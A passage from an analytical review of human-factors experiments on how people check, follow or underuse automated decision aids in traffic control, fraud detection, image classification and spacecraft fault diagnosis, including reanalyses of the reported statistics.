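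If participants had tended to copy the computer's suggestions, their answers should have matched the computer's more often when it answered first. There was no such difference, which also counts against widespread copying. With only 19 participants, the experiment could have missed a small tendency to copy.

Morar and Baber wrote in the abstract on this experiment that performance depended on whether the person or the computer answered first, but Morar reports in the thesis that it did not. The only result in the thesis that involves order is that, when the computer answered first, people were less accurate in the task with reasons than in the other task. The abstract might refer to this result, but it compares two tasks with the order held constant, so it does not show that order itself matters. The tests in the thesis give no good reason to think that seeing the computer's answer first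 made people more or less accurate.

#### Whom participants credited

At both levels of reliability, the median participant chose "your answer" as the final answer every time, but participants overall chose "computer suggestion" significantly more often when the computer was more reliable. They were also somewhat more likely to choose it when the two answers were the same, though the correlation was weak (a magnitude of about 0.2).

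Morar gives two possible explanations. People may rely more on a computer whose answer matches their own, or they may prefer to pass on accountability for the decision. When the two answers match, choosing between them doesn't affect the traffic, so the choice may well be about who gets the credit or the blame.

Reliability could have this effect even if people's opinion of the computer stayed the same. Suppose they credit the computer in one in ten of the cases where its answer agrees with theirs, and never otherwise. If their own answers are always right, they will credit it in 2.5 per cent of trials at the lower reliability and about 8 per cent at the higher. A more reliable computer agrees with them more often, so they have more chances to pick its answer without changing the result.

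### Two displays and three levels of reliability

In the third experiment, Morar compared two versions of the SPEEDD traffic display. The 24 participants were aged 22 to 29, and none had worked in traffic management. The computer's recommendations were right 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the time.

Participants dealt with two kinds of event. When the main road was congested, the nearby ramp needed a low metering rate, so they had to reduce the rate if it was high and leave it alone if it was already low. When cars built up on the ramp, which was called an overflow, the ramp needed a high rate, so they had to raise the rate if it was low and leave it alone if it was already high. They could keep these rules in view throughout.

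Both displays gave the information needed to apply the rules. In the first version, a map showed congestion as a red circle, and a separate window underneath had bars for each ramp's metering rate and density of cars. Participants had to click on the map to see a camera picture. In the second, integrated version, the bars were on the map beside the ramps, congested stretches of road became thicker and red, and the camera picture switched automatically to the right place. This version followed the proximity compatibility principle, which holds that information people need to combine should be close together on the screen.

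Each trial began with a recommendation to raise the rate at a particular ramp, lower it or leave it unchanged. Participants worked out what kind of event it was and pressed "Act", which revealed the three options. They chose one and pressed "Submit". Morar counted the time before they pressed "Act" as information gathering. Each participant did ten trials with each combination of display and reliability, for a total of 60. Half the participants began with the first display and the other half with the integrated one, and the order of the reliability levels was random.

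| Measure | Separate windows | Integrated display |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering, median | 7.12 s | 2.63 s |
| Choosing and submitting, median | 5.89 s | 7.04 s |
| Whole trial, median | 14.30 s | 10.05 s |
| Correct decisions, median | 95% | 90% |
| Workload out of 100, mean | 59.1 | 52.5 |
| Usability out of 100, mean | 49.4 | 69.4 |

The integrated display saved about four seconds per trial, but participants using it took about a second longer to choose and submit an answer. They could still see the map after pressing "Act", so some may have pressed it sooner and finished looking afterwards. If so, the display shortened information gathering by less than the table suggests. The differences in accuracy and workload were not statistically significant, although the difference in workload came close.

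Participants clearly preferred the integrated display. Kibangou, Artikis and colleagues (2017), in *An Integrated and Scalable Platform for Proactive Event-Driven Traffic Management*, report what appears to be the same comparison, also with 24 people. On the System Usability Scale, a questionnaire of ten statements, they give median scores of 49 for the older display and 69 for the integrated one. Morar gives these figures as means, with medians of 50 and 77.5. On both measures, the integrated display passes the usual threshold for acceptable usability (65 according to Kibangou and colleagues, 68 according to Morar) and the older one does not.

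Reliability had no significant effect on information gathering time with either display. Participants spent about as long looking at the data when four in five recommendations were right as when four in five were wrong. The only sign of adjustment was that, with separate windows, they completed the whole trial faster at 80 per cent reliability than at 50 per cent. An overall test of trial time with the integrated display showed no effect.

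People did not look less when the computer was more reliable, although they had less to gain from looking. This may be because they had only ten trials in which to notice a change in reliability, and because looking was probably still worth the effort at 80 per cent reliability. Participants got 92 per cent of their decisions right at that level, 12 percentage points more than if they had accepted every recommendation. With the integrated display, they spent under three seconds gathering information and a few more seconds answering.

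On average, participants got 84 per cent right when the computer's reliability was 20 per cent, and 86 per cent when it was 50 per cent. With the integrated display, median accuracy was 85 per cent at the lowest reliability and 95 per cent at the highest, while reliability had no significant effect with separate windows. Morar suggests that an integrated display may make people trust the computer more and miss more of its errors. This is possible, but Morar did not directly test whether reliability affected accuracy more with one display than with the other. Decision match did not differ significantly between the displays. It probably would have if people had followed the computer much more with one of them.

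### Did participants sense how reliable the computer was?

Decision match in this experiment averaged 24.0, 48.7 and 78.3 per cent when the computer was 20, 50 and 80 per cent reliable. Morar again concludes that people could tell how reliable the computer was and followed it accordingly.

In the thesis, Morar anticipates the objection that people who are always right will match the computer exactly as often as it is right. Morar replies that participants were not always right. At the lowest reliability their accuracy was 84 per cent, so they could have matched the computer as little as 4 per cent of the time, but they matched it close to 20 per cent. Morar adds that matching the computer and being correct are not linked, because participants chose a change to the rate instead of accepting or rejecting the recommendation.

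A match of 4 per cent was unlikely, though, because participants would have had to get every answer right when the computer was wrong and four out of five wrong when it was right. A better comparison is with people who ignore the computer but are as accurate as the participants were. This comparison is not in the thesis, but it takes only a short calculation.

Let r be the computer's reliability and a the person's accuracy. When the computer is right, someone who ignores it will match it whenever she is right too. When it is wrong, she will match it only if she makes the same mistake. There are three possible answers, and so two wrong ones. If her errors are spread evenly over the two, half of them will match the computer's. Her decision match is then:

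match = ra + (1 − r)(1 − a)/2

At 20 per cent reliability, this is 0.2 × 0.84 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.232.

| Reliability | Accuracy | Match if people ignore the computer | Observed match | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 23.2% | 24.0% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 86% | 46.5% | 48.7% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 92% | 74.4% | 78.3% | 1.9 |

At 20 and 50 per cent reliability, the observed match is within one standard error of the match expected if participants had read no recommendations. Match scores close to the computer's reliability are therefore not evidence that participants sensed how reliable it was. This holds even though participants chose a rate change instead of accepting or rejecting a recommendation, because someone who ignores the computer can also choose a rate change.

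At 80 per cent reliability, the observed match is about four points higher than the calculation predicts, or roughly two standard errors. Participants may have followed the computer on some of these trials, or may also have tended to make the same mistakes as the computer, for example by misreading an event in a way that fit its wrong recommendation. Morar's removal of slow trials, 13.68 per cent of the total, could also have contributed, because if the computer was wrong in a large share of them, its reliability in the remaining trials was above 80 per cent.

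#### How often they could have followed bad advice

The same figures limit how often participants could have followed wrong recommendations. When the computer is right, a correct answer also matches its recommendation, so any difference between accuracy and match must come from trials where it is wrong. At 80 per cent reliability, the computer was wrong in 20 per cent of trials, and accuracy was about 14 points higher than match. On the trials where it was wrong, the share of correct answers must therefore have been about 69 points higher than the share that copied its mistake. The two shares cannot add up to more than 100 per cent, so participants copied the mistake in at most 16 per cent of those trials.

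At the two lower levels of reliability, the upper limit is about 13 per cent. These limits include cases where a participant made the same mistake independently. They depend on the remaining trials having roughly the intended reliability, but not on how errors were spread over the wrong answers. In this experiment, therefore, automation bias could have affected at most a small minority of the decisions where it could do harm.

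#### What the rise in accuracy suggests

The change in accuracy is better evidence that the recommendations had some influence. Participants were right 84 per cent of the time at the lowest level of reliability and 92 per cent at the highest. If they had ignored the computer, they should have done equally well at every level.

That rise in accuracy does not seem to have come from participants blindly copying the computer on a fixed share of trials and working alone on the rest. They would have had to copy it about 13 per cent of the time to produce the rise, and would then have matched it about 32 per cent of the time at the lowest reliability, well above the 24 per cent that Morar observed.

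More plausibly, they used the recommendations to catch their own mistakes. Suppose that people working alone would be right 83 per cent of the time. When they compare their answers with the recommendations, they correct two thirds of their mistakes in cases where the computer is right, and they never change a correct answer to a wrong one. Their accuracy would then be about 85, 89 and 92 per cent at the three levels of reliability, and their answers would match the recommendations 26, 51 and 77 per cent of the time. All six figures are within three percentage points of the observed ones.

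These imaginary people behave the same way at every level of reliability. They gain more from a reliable computer because it gives the right answer more often when they have made a mistake. Participants could therefore have produced these results without noticing how reliable the computer was. They may have noticed anyway, since anyone who worked out the answers for ten trials would almost certainly see whether the computer had agreed with two of them or eight.

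This explanation also fits the steady information gathering times, since people who always look at the data before answering would take about the same time however reliable the recommendations were. But Morar had no eye tracker for the second and third experiments, so we cannot tell whether participants read the recommendation first and tested it against the data, or worked out an answer and then glanced at the recommendation.

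### From the experiments to the control room

Based on the first experiment, Morar suggested placing related panels together or prompting operators to acknowledge when panels show different ramps. Either change might help the students who missed the mismatches. Designers could also have a program do this check instead of people, since it can easily compare four ramp numbers.

After the first experiment, Morar also proposed that when the computer is unreliable or has little confidence in a recommendation, it should hide the recommendation until the user has answered. The second experiment did not support this idea, as participants did no better when they answered first. The form took up nearly 40 per cent of the time on the trials that required it, which is a reason to drop it. Morar would have the computer give reasons instead of the operator. However, as the thesis acknowledges, the experiment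 could not show the effect of the computer's reasons alone, because participants and the computer always gave reasons on the same trials.

Based on the third experiment, Morar suggests using separate windows when the computer's reliability is low and the integrated display otherwise. This suggestion is weakly supported because accuracy did not differ significantly between the two displays. The system would also have to detect when it was unreliable, and Morar points out that a computer working from corrupt data can report high confidence and be completely wrong. Partly for this reason, Morar thinks it might be better to show operators the grounds for a recommendation than a confidence level. Morar also argues that people can judge a computer's reliability for themselves, although the decision match figures do not establish this, and that they may conform to the computer when they see its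 confidence level. The evidence for this conformity comes from a fourth experiment, but the thesis does not report its methods or results.

A real system could be considerably more reliable than the computer in these experiments. Kibangou and colleagues report that 91 per cent of SPEEDD's congestion forecasts were correct in tests on simulated traffic, and that the forecasts came three to four minutes before the congestion. Forecasting congestion is a different task from recommending a metering rate. But if the recommendations were similarly reliable, they would be right about as often as Morar's participants were on a much simplified version of the job, and operators would need to be careful about overruling them.

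The final SPEEDD platform also reduced the need for operators to approve each metering rate. According to Kibangou and colleagues, operators can accept, modify or reject a suggested action, but ramp metering handles some events automatically, so operators need not be alerted to them. Operators can also set a minimum metering rate so that drivers do not wait too long on a ramp.

The platform can coordinate several ramps, which makes its decisions harder to check. In a simulation of five weeks of traffic, controlling each ramp separately reduced the total time spent by 9.9 per cent, and coordinating them reduced it by 13.6 per cent. When coordinating ramps, the system sometimes holds cars back on a ramp with no congestion nearby because the road further along is about to fill up. This would look like a mistake under the rules in Morar's experiments, by which the rate should go up when the ramp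 is filling up, the rate is low and the road beside it is clear. An operator who checked the recommendation against the data for that ramp would reject good advice, and reading the same data more carefully would make her more confident in rejecting it.

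## Experiments with systems that are reliable but not perfect

Morar's participants usually chose better metering rates than the computer, so they lost little by working from the data. Checking is harder to defend when the system is more accurate than the person. That was the case in Starke and Baber's study of financial fraud detection, but most participants kept searching for evidence much as they had before.

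### A fraud detector with a stated reliability

The study was part of SPEEDD, the project that also produced the ramp metering screen. Starke and Baber had 36 people do a fraud detection task, first alone and then with a system that highlighted important sources of information. They randomly assigned people to four groups and told one group that the system was 100 per cent reliable, one 90 per cent, and one 80 per cent. They gave the last group no figure.

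Only the group with the supposedly perfect system followed its suggestions systematically. Their median accuracy rose to 100 per cent, while their decision time and the number of sources they looked at fell by half. In the other three groups, the system had no effect on most measures of where people looked, and participants were right less often than the system. Starke and Baber conclude that these participants trusted their own, significantly worse, performance more than the system's suggestions.

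If people had checked in proportion to the risk of an error, the 90 per cent group should have looked at fewer sources than the 80 per cent group. With about nine people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. But the change in the 100 per cent group was large, and practice does not explain it, because every group had done the task alone first.

The people who were told that the system was perfect were right to stop checking. Those who were told it was 80 or 90 per cent reliable had some reason to check, but they made poor use of what they saw. They were right less often than the system, so they must have rejected good suggestions more often than they corrected bad ones. Morar's participants also kept checking, but they did better than an 80 per cent reliable computer because they had a simple rule for interpreting the data.

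It is less clear what the 100 per cent group stopped doing. These participants may have halved their search by accepting the system's suggestions without checking, or by checking each case against only the sources the system highlighted. Highlighted sources point to evidence, so someone who reads only those can still check a case while looking at fewer sources and finishing sooner.

### How far people fall short of the best combination

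Bartlett and McCarley measured the loss more exactly in three experiments with orange and blue images. The experiments had 40, 37 and 36 people, and Bartlett and McCarley left out five who could barely do the task alone. The aid's verdict appeared for one second, and then the image stayed on the screen until the person answered. Participants knew more about the aid than most operators know about their systems at work, because Bartlett and McCarley told them it was right 93 per cent of the time, gave them 50 practice trials with it, and showed "Correct!" or "Incorrect!" after every answer.

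Participants were right about 90 per cent of the time with the aid and 84 per cent without it, and the best possible score was 96 per cent. The aid helped them, but they would have done better by copying its answers without looking at the images.

Bartlett and McCarley compared this performance with seven ways of combining two judgements. The table shows how much the sensitivity (d′) predicted by each one exceeded participants' actual sensitivity across all three experiments.

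| How the person and the aid decide | Predicted d′ minus observed d′ |
|---|---|
| Average their evidence, with more weight for the more accurate judge | 1.00 |
| Average their evidence with equal weights | 0.92 |
| The person demands the right amount of extra evidence before contradicting the aid | 0.69 |
| Answer "blue" only if both say blue | 0.46 |
| Always follow the more accurate judge | 0.29 |
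| Follow the aid in 93 per cent of disagreements | 0.11 |
| Toss a coin when they disagree | −0.27 |

Participants did better than a coin toss but worse than every other method, although the small difference between their results and those of the 93 per cent rule could have been due to chance. They probably weren't using that rule, because they favoured the aid's verdict much less than the rule would require.

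Two accounts of what participants did fit the data about equally well. In the first, a person demands extra evidence before contradicting the aid, but not enough. In the second, she defers to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, however sure she is of her own answer. Bartlett and McCarley favour the first account, because the second fits only if participants' rates of deferring are spread evenly from never to always, with no common tendency. The difference matters in practice because an operator who overrules the system mainly when her own evidence is strong does less damage than one who overrules it regardless of her evidence.

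Their estimates also show how much more evidence participants should have required before overruling the aid. The best cutoff for a participant's own evidence was 1.19 standard deviations from the neutral point, in favour of the aid's answer. On average, participants moved theirs by only 0.54 when the aid's answer was orange and 0.60 when it was blue. In terms of odds, they overruled the aid once their own evidence favoured the other colour by between 3 and 4 to 1, when they should have waited for 13 to 1. Their cutoff would have suited an aid that was right a little under 80 per cent of the time.

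#### Ratings that nobody used

In two of the three experiments, the aid also rated the strength of its evidence, as in "Orange 2.14". Given how Bartlett and McCarley generated these ratings, 2.14 meant odds of about 600 to 1 that the aid was right, and 0.3 meant about 2.5 to 1. Someone who accepted the aid's answer when the rating was high and relied on her own eyes when it was low would have avoided many errors.

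Participants seem to have ignored the ratings. The aid raised their d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments with ratings, and by 0.55 in the one without. In the experiment with the 0.58 gain, participants also earned five points for each right answer and lost five for each wrong one, which made no clear difference. They knew only that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be right, so they could not tell that a rating of 2.14 meant it was almost certain to be right. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants may have wanted to avoid the effort of reading and remembering the number.

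Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, reports three more experiments in which people still used the aid very inefficiently, even when it gave its advice in better formats (raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios or verbal descriptions). *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the underuse in a security screening task, where people looked for a target instead of judging coloured dots.

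### Why the shortfall shrinks as the aid gets worse

Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people an aid that was right 60, 85 or 96 per cent of the time. The two better aids improved their performance, but the 60 per cent aid did not. People with the 60 per cent aid came close to the best performance possible with it, while those with the better aids fell well short of the best performance possible with theirs.

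Bartlett points out that the less accurate an aid is, the closer the best strategy comes to ignoring it. Someone who gives every aid too little weight will therefore look almost ideal with a poor one, even if they judge it no more wisely than a good one. The formula for perfectly pooled evidence makes this effect easy to calculate for a person who is right 84 per cent of the time alone.

| Aid's reliability | Best accuracy together | Percentage points lost by ignoring the aid |
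|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84.9% | 0.8 |
| 85% | 92.5% | 8.4 |
| 93% | 96.4% | 12.3 |
| 96% | 97.8% | 13.7 |

If she ignores the 60 per cent aid, she loses less than one correct decision in a hundred, but if she ignores the 96 per cent aid, she loses nearly 14. The shortfall can therefore grow even if people rely more on better aids, as long as they do not increase their reliance enough, so it does not show that people are especially suspicious of nearly perfect systems.

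*Leaving money on the table* (2026) varied the difficulty of the task and the reliability of the aid in an experiment with 127 participants. Participants fell furthest below the best possible performance when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The study attributes this to participants not depending more on the aid when it was more reliable or the task was harder.

According to *Online Supplement 1* to that study, the best cutoff is the logarithm of the odds that the aid is right, divided by the person's own d′, so it has to move further when the task is harder and d′ is lower. With a 93 per cent aid, someone with a d′ of 2 should move her cutoff by about 1.3 standard deviations, while someone with a d′ of 1 should move it by 2.6. A person who makes the same modest adjustment in both cases will be much further from the best cutoff in the harder one. Judging the effect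 of one ramp on a whole motorway is a hard task, so an operator doing it has the most to lose by relying too much on her own judgement.

### Whether a poor aid is worse than none

A bad aid can do harm even though people are free to ignore it, because it takes up attention and people may follow it when they should not. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon proposed that aids below about 70 per cent reliability are more likely to reduce performance than to improve it. Their figure is still a common rule of thumb.

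According to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), Wickens and Dixon collected 16 studies in which people could see the raw data and knew that the aid was imperfect. The studies provided 35 comparisons between performance with and without an aid, each scored 1 for a significant improvement with the aid, −1 for a significant decline and 0 otherwise, with a few scores of 2 or −2. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero, where the aid neither helps nor hurts, at 70 per cent reliability, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77.

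Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to give to more controllers. They used the size of each effect instead of its significance, because significance depends partly on how many people took part. With 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the line crossed zero at 65 per cent. The confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 per cent, which is too wide for a useful design rule.

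Only two of the 12 studies showed any harm. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and Rein and colleagues point out that without them there would be no crossing point to estimate. Every comparison with an aid below 67 per cent reliability also comes from those two studies, in which people flew a simulated aircraft or operated drones while the aid helped with a lower-priority task. In all 19 comparisons where people had only one task, they did better with the aid. It is therefore unclear from these results how much of the harm came from a poor aid and how much from having too much to do. When people used Bartlett and McCarley's 60 per cent reliable aid in a single task, it didn't help, but it did no harm.

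A reliability figure also depends on what counts as a case. One aid in the collection was 95 per cent reliable, but it caught only 40 per cent of the events it was meant to detect, and only 40 per cent of its alerts were true. Its reliability was high because there was usually nothing to detect, and its silence then counted as correct. The conflict program was above the 65 per cent mark if Rein and colleagues counted every pair of aircraft that it rightly ignored, and below it if they counted none. An operator who is told that her system is 95 per cent reliable may therefore know very little about whether a particular alert is true.

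#### Checking when there is something else to do

In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a University of Michigan dissertation, Schuler (2024) pooled 22 studies of people doing two tasks at once. Unlike the earlier reviews, it examined how people responded to the system and distinguished between following it blindly and checking it. For every extra percentage point of alarms that were true, blind following rose by 0.74 points and checking fell by 0.52. When the system was silent, for every extra point of accuracy, blind acceptance rose by 0.89 points and checking fell by 0.90.

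The lines for blind following and checking cross at about 70 per cent for alarms and 60 per cent for silences. Schuler notes that this is close to Wickens and Dixon's threshold and suggests that people check when they should. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because Wickens and Dixon estimated where an aid stops being useful, while Schuler estimated where people are as likely to follow it blindly as to check it. The data on checking also come from only three publications for alarms and two for silences, compared with 12 and nine for blind following, so the lines partly compare people in different experiments. The direction of the effect is better supported than the crossing points.

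Even so, these people checked less as the system improved, unlike Morar's participants and most of Starke and Baber's. This is probably because checking interrupted another task. In Schuler's own experiments, people used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while an aid watched for threats. To check the aid, they had to switch from the tracking display to another one, with a half-second delay each way. They accepted somewhat less accurate threat detection so that they could spend more time tracking. Morar's participants had the data within easy reach and no second task, so they had little reason to check less when the computer was more reliable.

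People may also react differently to different kinds of error. Schuler describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which blind following of alarms fell by about 25 per cent when the share of true alarms dropped from 90 to 70 per cent. Blind acceptance of silences fell by about as much when their accuracy dropped only from 98 to 93 per cent. Gérard and Manzey thought people were especially keen to avoid missing something. If so, an operator might tolerate a system that sometimes proposes a needless change to a metering rate, but start watching the ramps herself after it has overlooked a few queues.

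### What information people seek

People who check a recommendation might want to test it or might just want reassurance. Ben Yaakov, Denisova and colleagues (2025), in *Normative or Confirmative*, examined this by letting people buy advice that overlapped to varying degrees with what they already knew. They analysed the choices of 456 people deciding whether imaginary patients needed treatment. Participants saw a number showing how serious each patient's condition was. For five points, they could also see a system's verdict, shown as a red or green rectangle, on each of the next 40 patients. Depending on the group, the system was right 68, 77 or 84 per cent of the time, and the correlation between its evidence and the patient's number was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

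People bought the advice about 60 per cent of the time. The odds of buying were roughly a fifth as high for a fully correlated system as for an independent one, and rose about fivefold with each extra unit of the system's d′. Most people thus seem to have wanted new information more than agreement. They were right to want it, since those who bought advice had an average d′ of 1.83, compared with 1.53 for those who did not, and the benefit was largest when the system was independent.

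Some people paid for a system even though it gave them no new information. Ben Yaakov and colleagues suggest that a coloured rectangle may be easier to use than a number, or that people like to gather information even when it is worthless. An operator who checks a recommendation against a graph drawn from the same sensors makes a similar mistake.

The effect of correlation on trust depended on the system's accuracy. For the two more accurate systems, people trusted the independent version most, rating it 7.86 out of 10 for the most accurate system. For the least accurate system, they rated the fully correlated version 3.89 and the independent version 3.50. People may trust a weak system slightly more when it agrees with them. This finding needs some caution because the study's formula would make every fully correlated system exactly as accurate as the patient's number, whatever its intended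 accuracy.

In an online experiment with 171 participants, reported in *Selective access to decision support as a function of event uncertainty* (Ben-Yaakov, McCarley and Meyer, 2023), people were more likely to seek additional information about uncertain events. This is sensible, because more information is most likely to change a decision when the evidence so far is balanced.

*Do People Willfully Ignore Decision Support?* tested whether people also avoid a system because they would rather not learn that their own answer was poor. It used a knapsack problem, in which people choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit. Participants did not avoid support that might suggest revising their first choice, but they did seem to avoid information that could tempt them to act selfishly, perhaps to hold themselves to a more generous decision. Pride therefore does not seem to stop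 people from consulting a system, though it could still affect how much weight they give its advice.

### Why people give a good system too little weight

Starke and Baber's explanation is that people overrate their own judgement. Bartlett and McCarley's figures allow a rough test of this. If participants correctly believed that the aid was right 93 per cent of the time, their cutoff would make sense only if they thought they could get about 99 per cent of the images right alone. That is hard to believe, because they had seen "Incorrect!" after roughly one in six of their unaided answers. It is more plausible that they overrated themselves by less and also underrated the aid. The same cutoff would suit someone who thought that she was right 93 per cent of the time and the aid about 85 per cent.

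Another explanation comes from research on advice between people. In a typical judge-advisor experiment, a person estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. The weight on advice is how far she moves towards the adviser's estimate, as a share of the distance between the two estimates. If she and the adviser are equally accurate and make independent errors, she should move halfway, but people typically move only about a third of the way. A common explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimates but cannot see the adviser's reasons.

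Bartlett and McCarley's participants were in a similar position. They could see the image but not the aid's evidence, apart from a number they did not use, and they moved their cutoff about half as far as they should have. The explanation fits Starke and Baber's results less well. Their system highlighted the important sources, so people could see at least some of the grounds for its suggestions, but most still searched as widely as before. However, the highlights did not show how the system weighed those sources.

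People may also react too strongly when they see a machine make a mistake, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, describe it as distrust of algorithmic advice, or a rapid drop in confidence after an error, larger than if a human adviser had made the same error. Bartlett and McCarley's participants saw their aid fail in about 7 per cent of trials, so they had many chances to react this way. The sharp divide between Starke and Baber's 100 and 90 per cent groups also looks like an intolerance of any error.

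Solans and colleagues found no such aversion in their experiments. More than 400 people played a game in which they drilled for oil on a map while a system suggested where to drill. They scored better with the system, and they drilled closer to its suggestions when it was more accurate. Solans and colleagues conclude that people relied on the system about as much as they should. But measuring reliance by how close people drilled to the suggestions has the same weakness as decision match. An accurate system suggests places with a lot of oil, so players who find those places themselves will drill near the suggestions without following them. The higher scores are better evidence that people used the advice.

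Players also had less chance to second-guess this system, because the oil stayed hidden until they drilled. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, people had the image in front of them and seemed able to find the answer in it themselves. This may partly explain why people used the advice well when drilling for oil but poorly when judging images. To find out whether errors matter, researchers would have to compare how much weight people give an aid just before and just after it makes a mistake. They can't tell from the overall shortfall, because it depends so heavily on how good the aid is.

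People may underuse aids partly for a reason unrelated to machines. Bartlett and McCarley cite earlier experiments in which people had to adjust their cutoff because signals became more common or one kind of mistake became more serious. They moved it in the right direction but not far enough. If people generally adjust too little, they will give too little weight to a good aid even if they trust it and judge their own ability fairly. This is perhaps the simplest explanation of the laboratory results, though it does not explain why Starke and Baber's participants changed so completely when they heard that the system was perfect.

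Caution is another possible explanation, though it accounts for checking recommendations much better than for overruling them. An analyst with a 90 per cent reliable system does not know which recommendations are wrong, and checking one takes her only a few seconds. But caution gave Bartlett and McCarley's participants no reason to overrule the aid when the odds were 3 or 4 to 1 in its favour, because calling an orange image blue was no worse for them than calling a blue one orange. At work, one kind of mistake is usually worse than the other. A bank may lose far more from a fraud that gets through than from a genuine payment that it delays, so an analyst who stops too many payments can be right less often than the system and still save the bank money.

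## Experiments in which people accept recommendations without checking

Morar's participants rarely followed wrong advice, and Bartlett and McCarley's gave good advice too little weight. Participants followed wrong advice more often in experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology. Engineering students there supervised a simulated spacecraft with a diagnostic aid that was right many times in a row and then gave a wrong diagnosis. Depending on the experiment, between about a fifth and three quarters of the students who had never seen the aid misdiagnose a fault followed the wrong diagnosis.

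The simulation, AutoCAMS, models a life-support system that keeps the oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity in a cabin within set limits. Now and then a valve leaks, a sensor breaks or another part fails. An alarm comes on, the aid displays a diagnosis, and the student has to make sure the right repair order goes out. The readings that would confirm or refute the diagnosis, such as tank levels and flow rates, stay hidden until she clicks on them, and then appear for ten seconds. Meanwhile, she has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute.

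Each fault produces its own pattern of readings, so the researchers could work out which readings a student had to open to be sure of a diagnosis. The computer logged which ones the student opened. This comparison measures checking much more directly than counting how often decisions match the recommendation. It also gives a fixed standard for judging complacency, although that standard is a complete check, which may be more checking than is worthwhile.

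### Following a diagnostic aid

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21 per cent of participants in an early experiment of the series followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. Participants who had seen the aid fail in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had not.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether a different kind of failure would have the same effect. They trained 24 students to diagnose faults by hand and then to work with the aid. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check. For half of the students, the aid also failed to raise the alarm for two of the ten faults in training. The main session lasted 100 minutes and had 14 faults. The aid missed two of these and misdiagnosed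 the last one.

The 23 students in the analysis opened an average of 60 per cent of the readings relevant to a diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the students followed the wrong diagnosis. Those who caught the mistake had opened 89 per cent of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, while those who missed it had opened 49 per cent. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to recognise that it was wrong.

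The missed alarms in training had no effect on how thoroughly students checked diagnoses or on how many followed the wrong one, but they made students watch the system more closely while no alarm was on. When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 80 per cent of the students who had only heard about failures overlooked it too, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. By the second missed fault, the gap had almost closed. Students evidently learned fast, but only about the function that had failed. Most noticed the second missed fault, and most then followed the wrong diagnosis of the next fault.

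#### Looking without seeing

Manzey and colleagues reported two larger experiments. The first had 56 students in four groups of 14. Three groups each used a different version of the aid, and the fourth worked without one. One version only named the cause of a fault, another also listed what to do about it, and the most automated one carried out all the steps once the student confirmed the diagnosis. Over two hours, the students with an aid received 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one.

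These students opened 93.5 per cent of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis. This figure is not directly comparable with Bahner and colleagues' 60 per cent, because they also counted readings that were useful but not essential. Students in the larger experiment also opened fewer inessential readings over time, which saved effort without making their checks less conclusive.

Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis, with no significant difference between the three versions of the aid. The fault was not too hard for the students to diagnose, since 13 of the 14 without an aid got it right. Of the 18 who followed the aid, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

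When the aid was right, the students who caught the mistake spent about as long on each reading as the others. When it was wrong, they slowed down, while the others kept their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the others had looked at the readings without taking them in.

To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students, all using the most automated version of the aid. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had followed the aid. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it had been much lower. The fifth student had noticed the contradiction but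 could not give a clear reason for following the aid anyway. Among the 77 who had rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

Four is a small number of students, and the questions came after the decision. Someone who has just accepted a diagnosis may misremember a reading to fit it. The unchanged pace in the first experiment is therefore better evidence that people looked at information without taking it in. Morar's weaker students did something similar when their eyes moved across the panels with mismatched ramp numbers. In both cases, a log of clicks or eye movements would make people's checks look more thorough than they were.

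Despite this, the aid helped the students in the first experiment on average. Those who used it got almost all of the 18 correctly diagnosed faults right, and 24 of the 42 students also got the one misdiagnosed fault right. Their overall score was about 98 per cent, compared with about 91 per cent for students without an aid and 95 per cent for anyone who accepted every diagnosis. Unlike Bartlett and McCarley's participants, the students did better with the aid than they or the aid would have done alone. Whether that makes their mistakes acceptable depends on how much harm one wrong repair can do.

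#### After a first failure

The second experiment also varied students' experience with the aid before the final fault. For half of them, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault. It then gave five or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one.

Of the 44 students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis, 2 followed the final one (4.5 per cent), compared with 9 of the 44 who had not (20 per cent). The difference was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because there were so few errors. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the aid fail early opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 per cent for the rest. Their trust in it dropped sharply and then slowly recovered, but they kept checking just as much.

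Students were no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis after a longer run of correct ones. Among those with no earlier failure, six followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three did after 20. Complacency may build up with each success over a longer period, but it did not within two hours.

### Checking an AI assistant's answers

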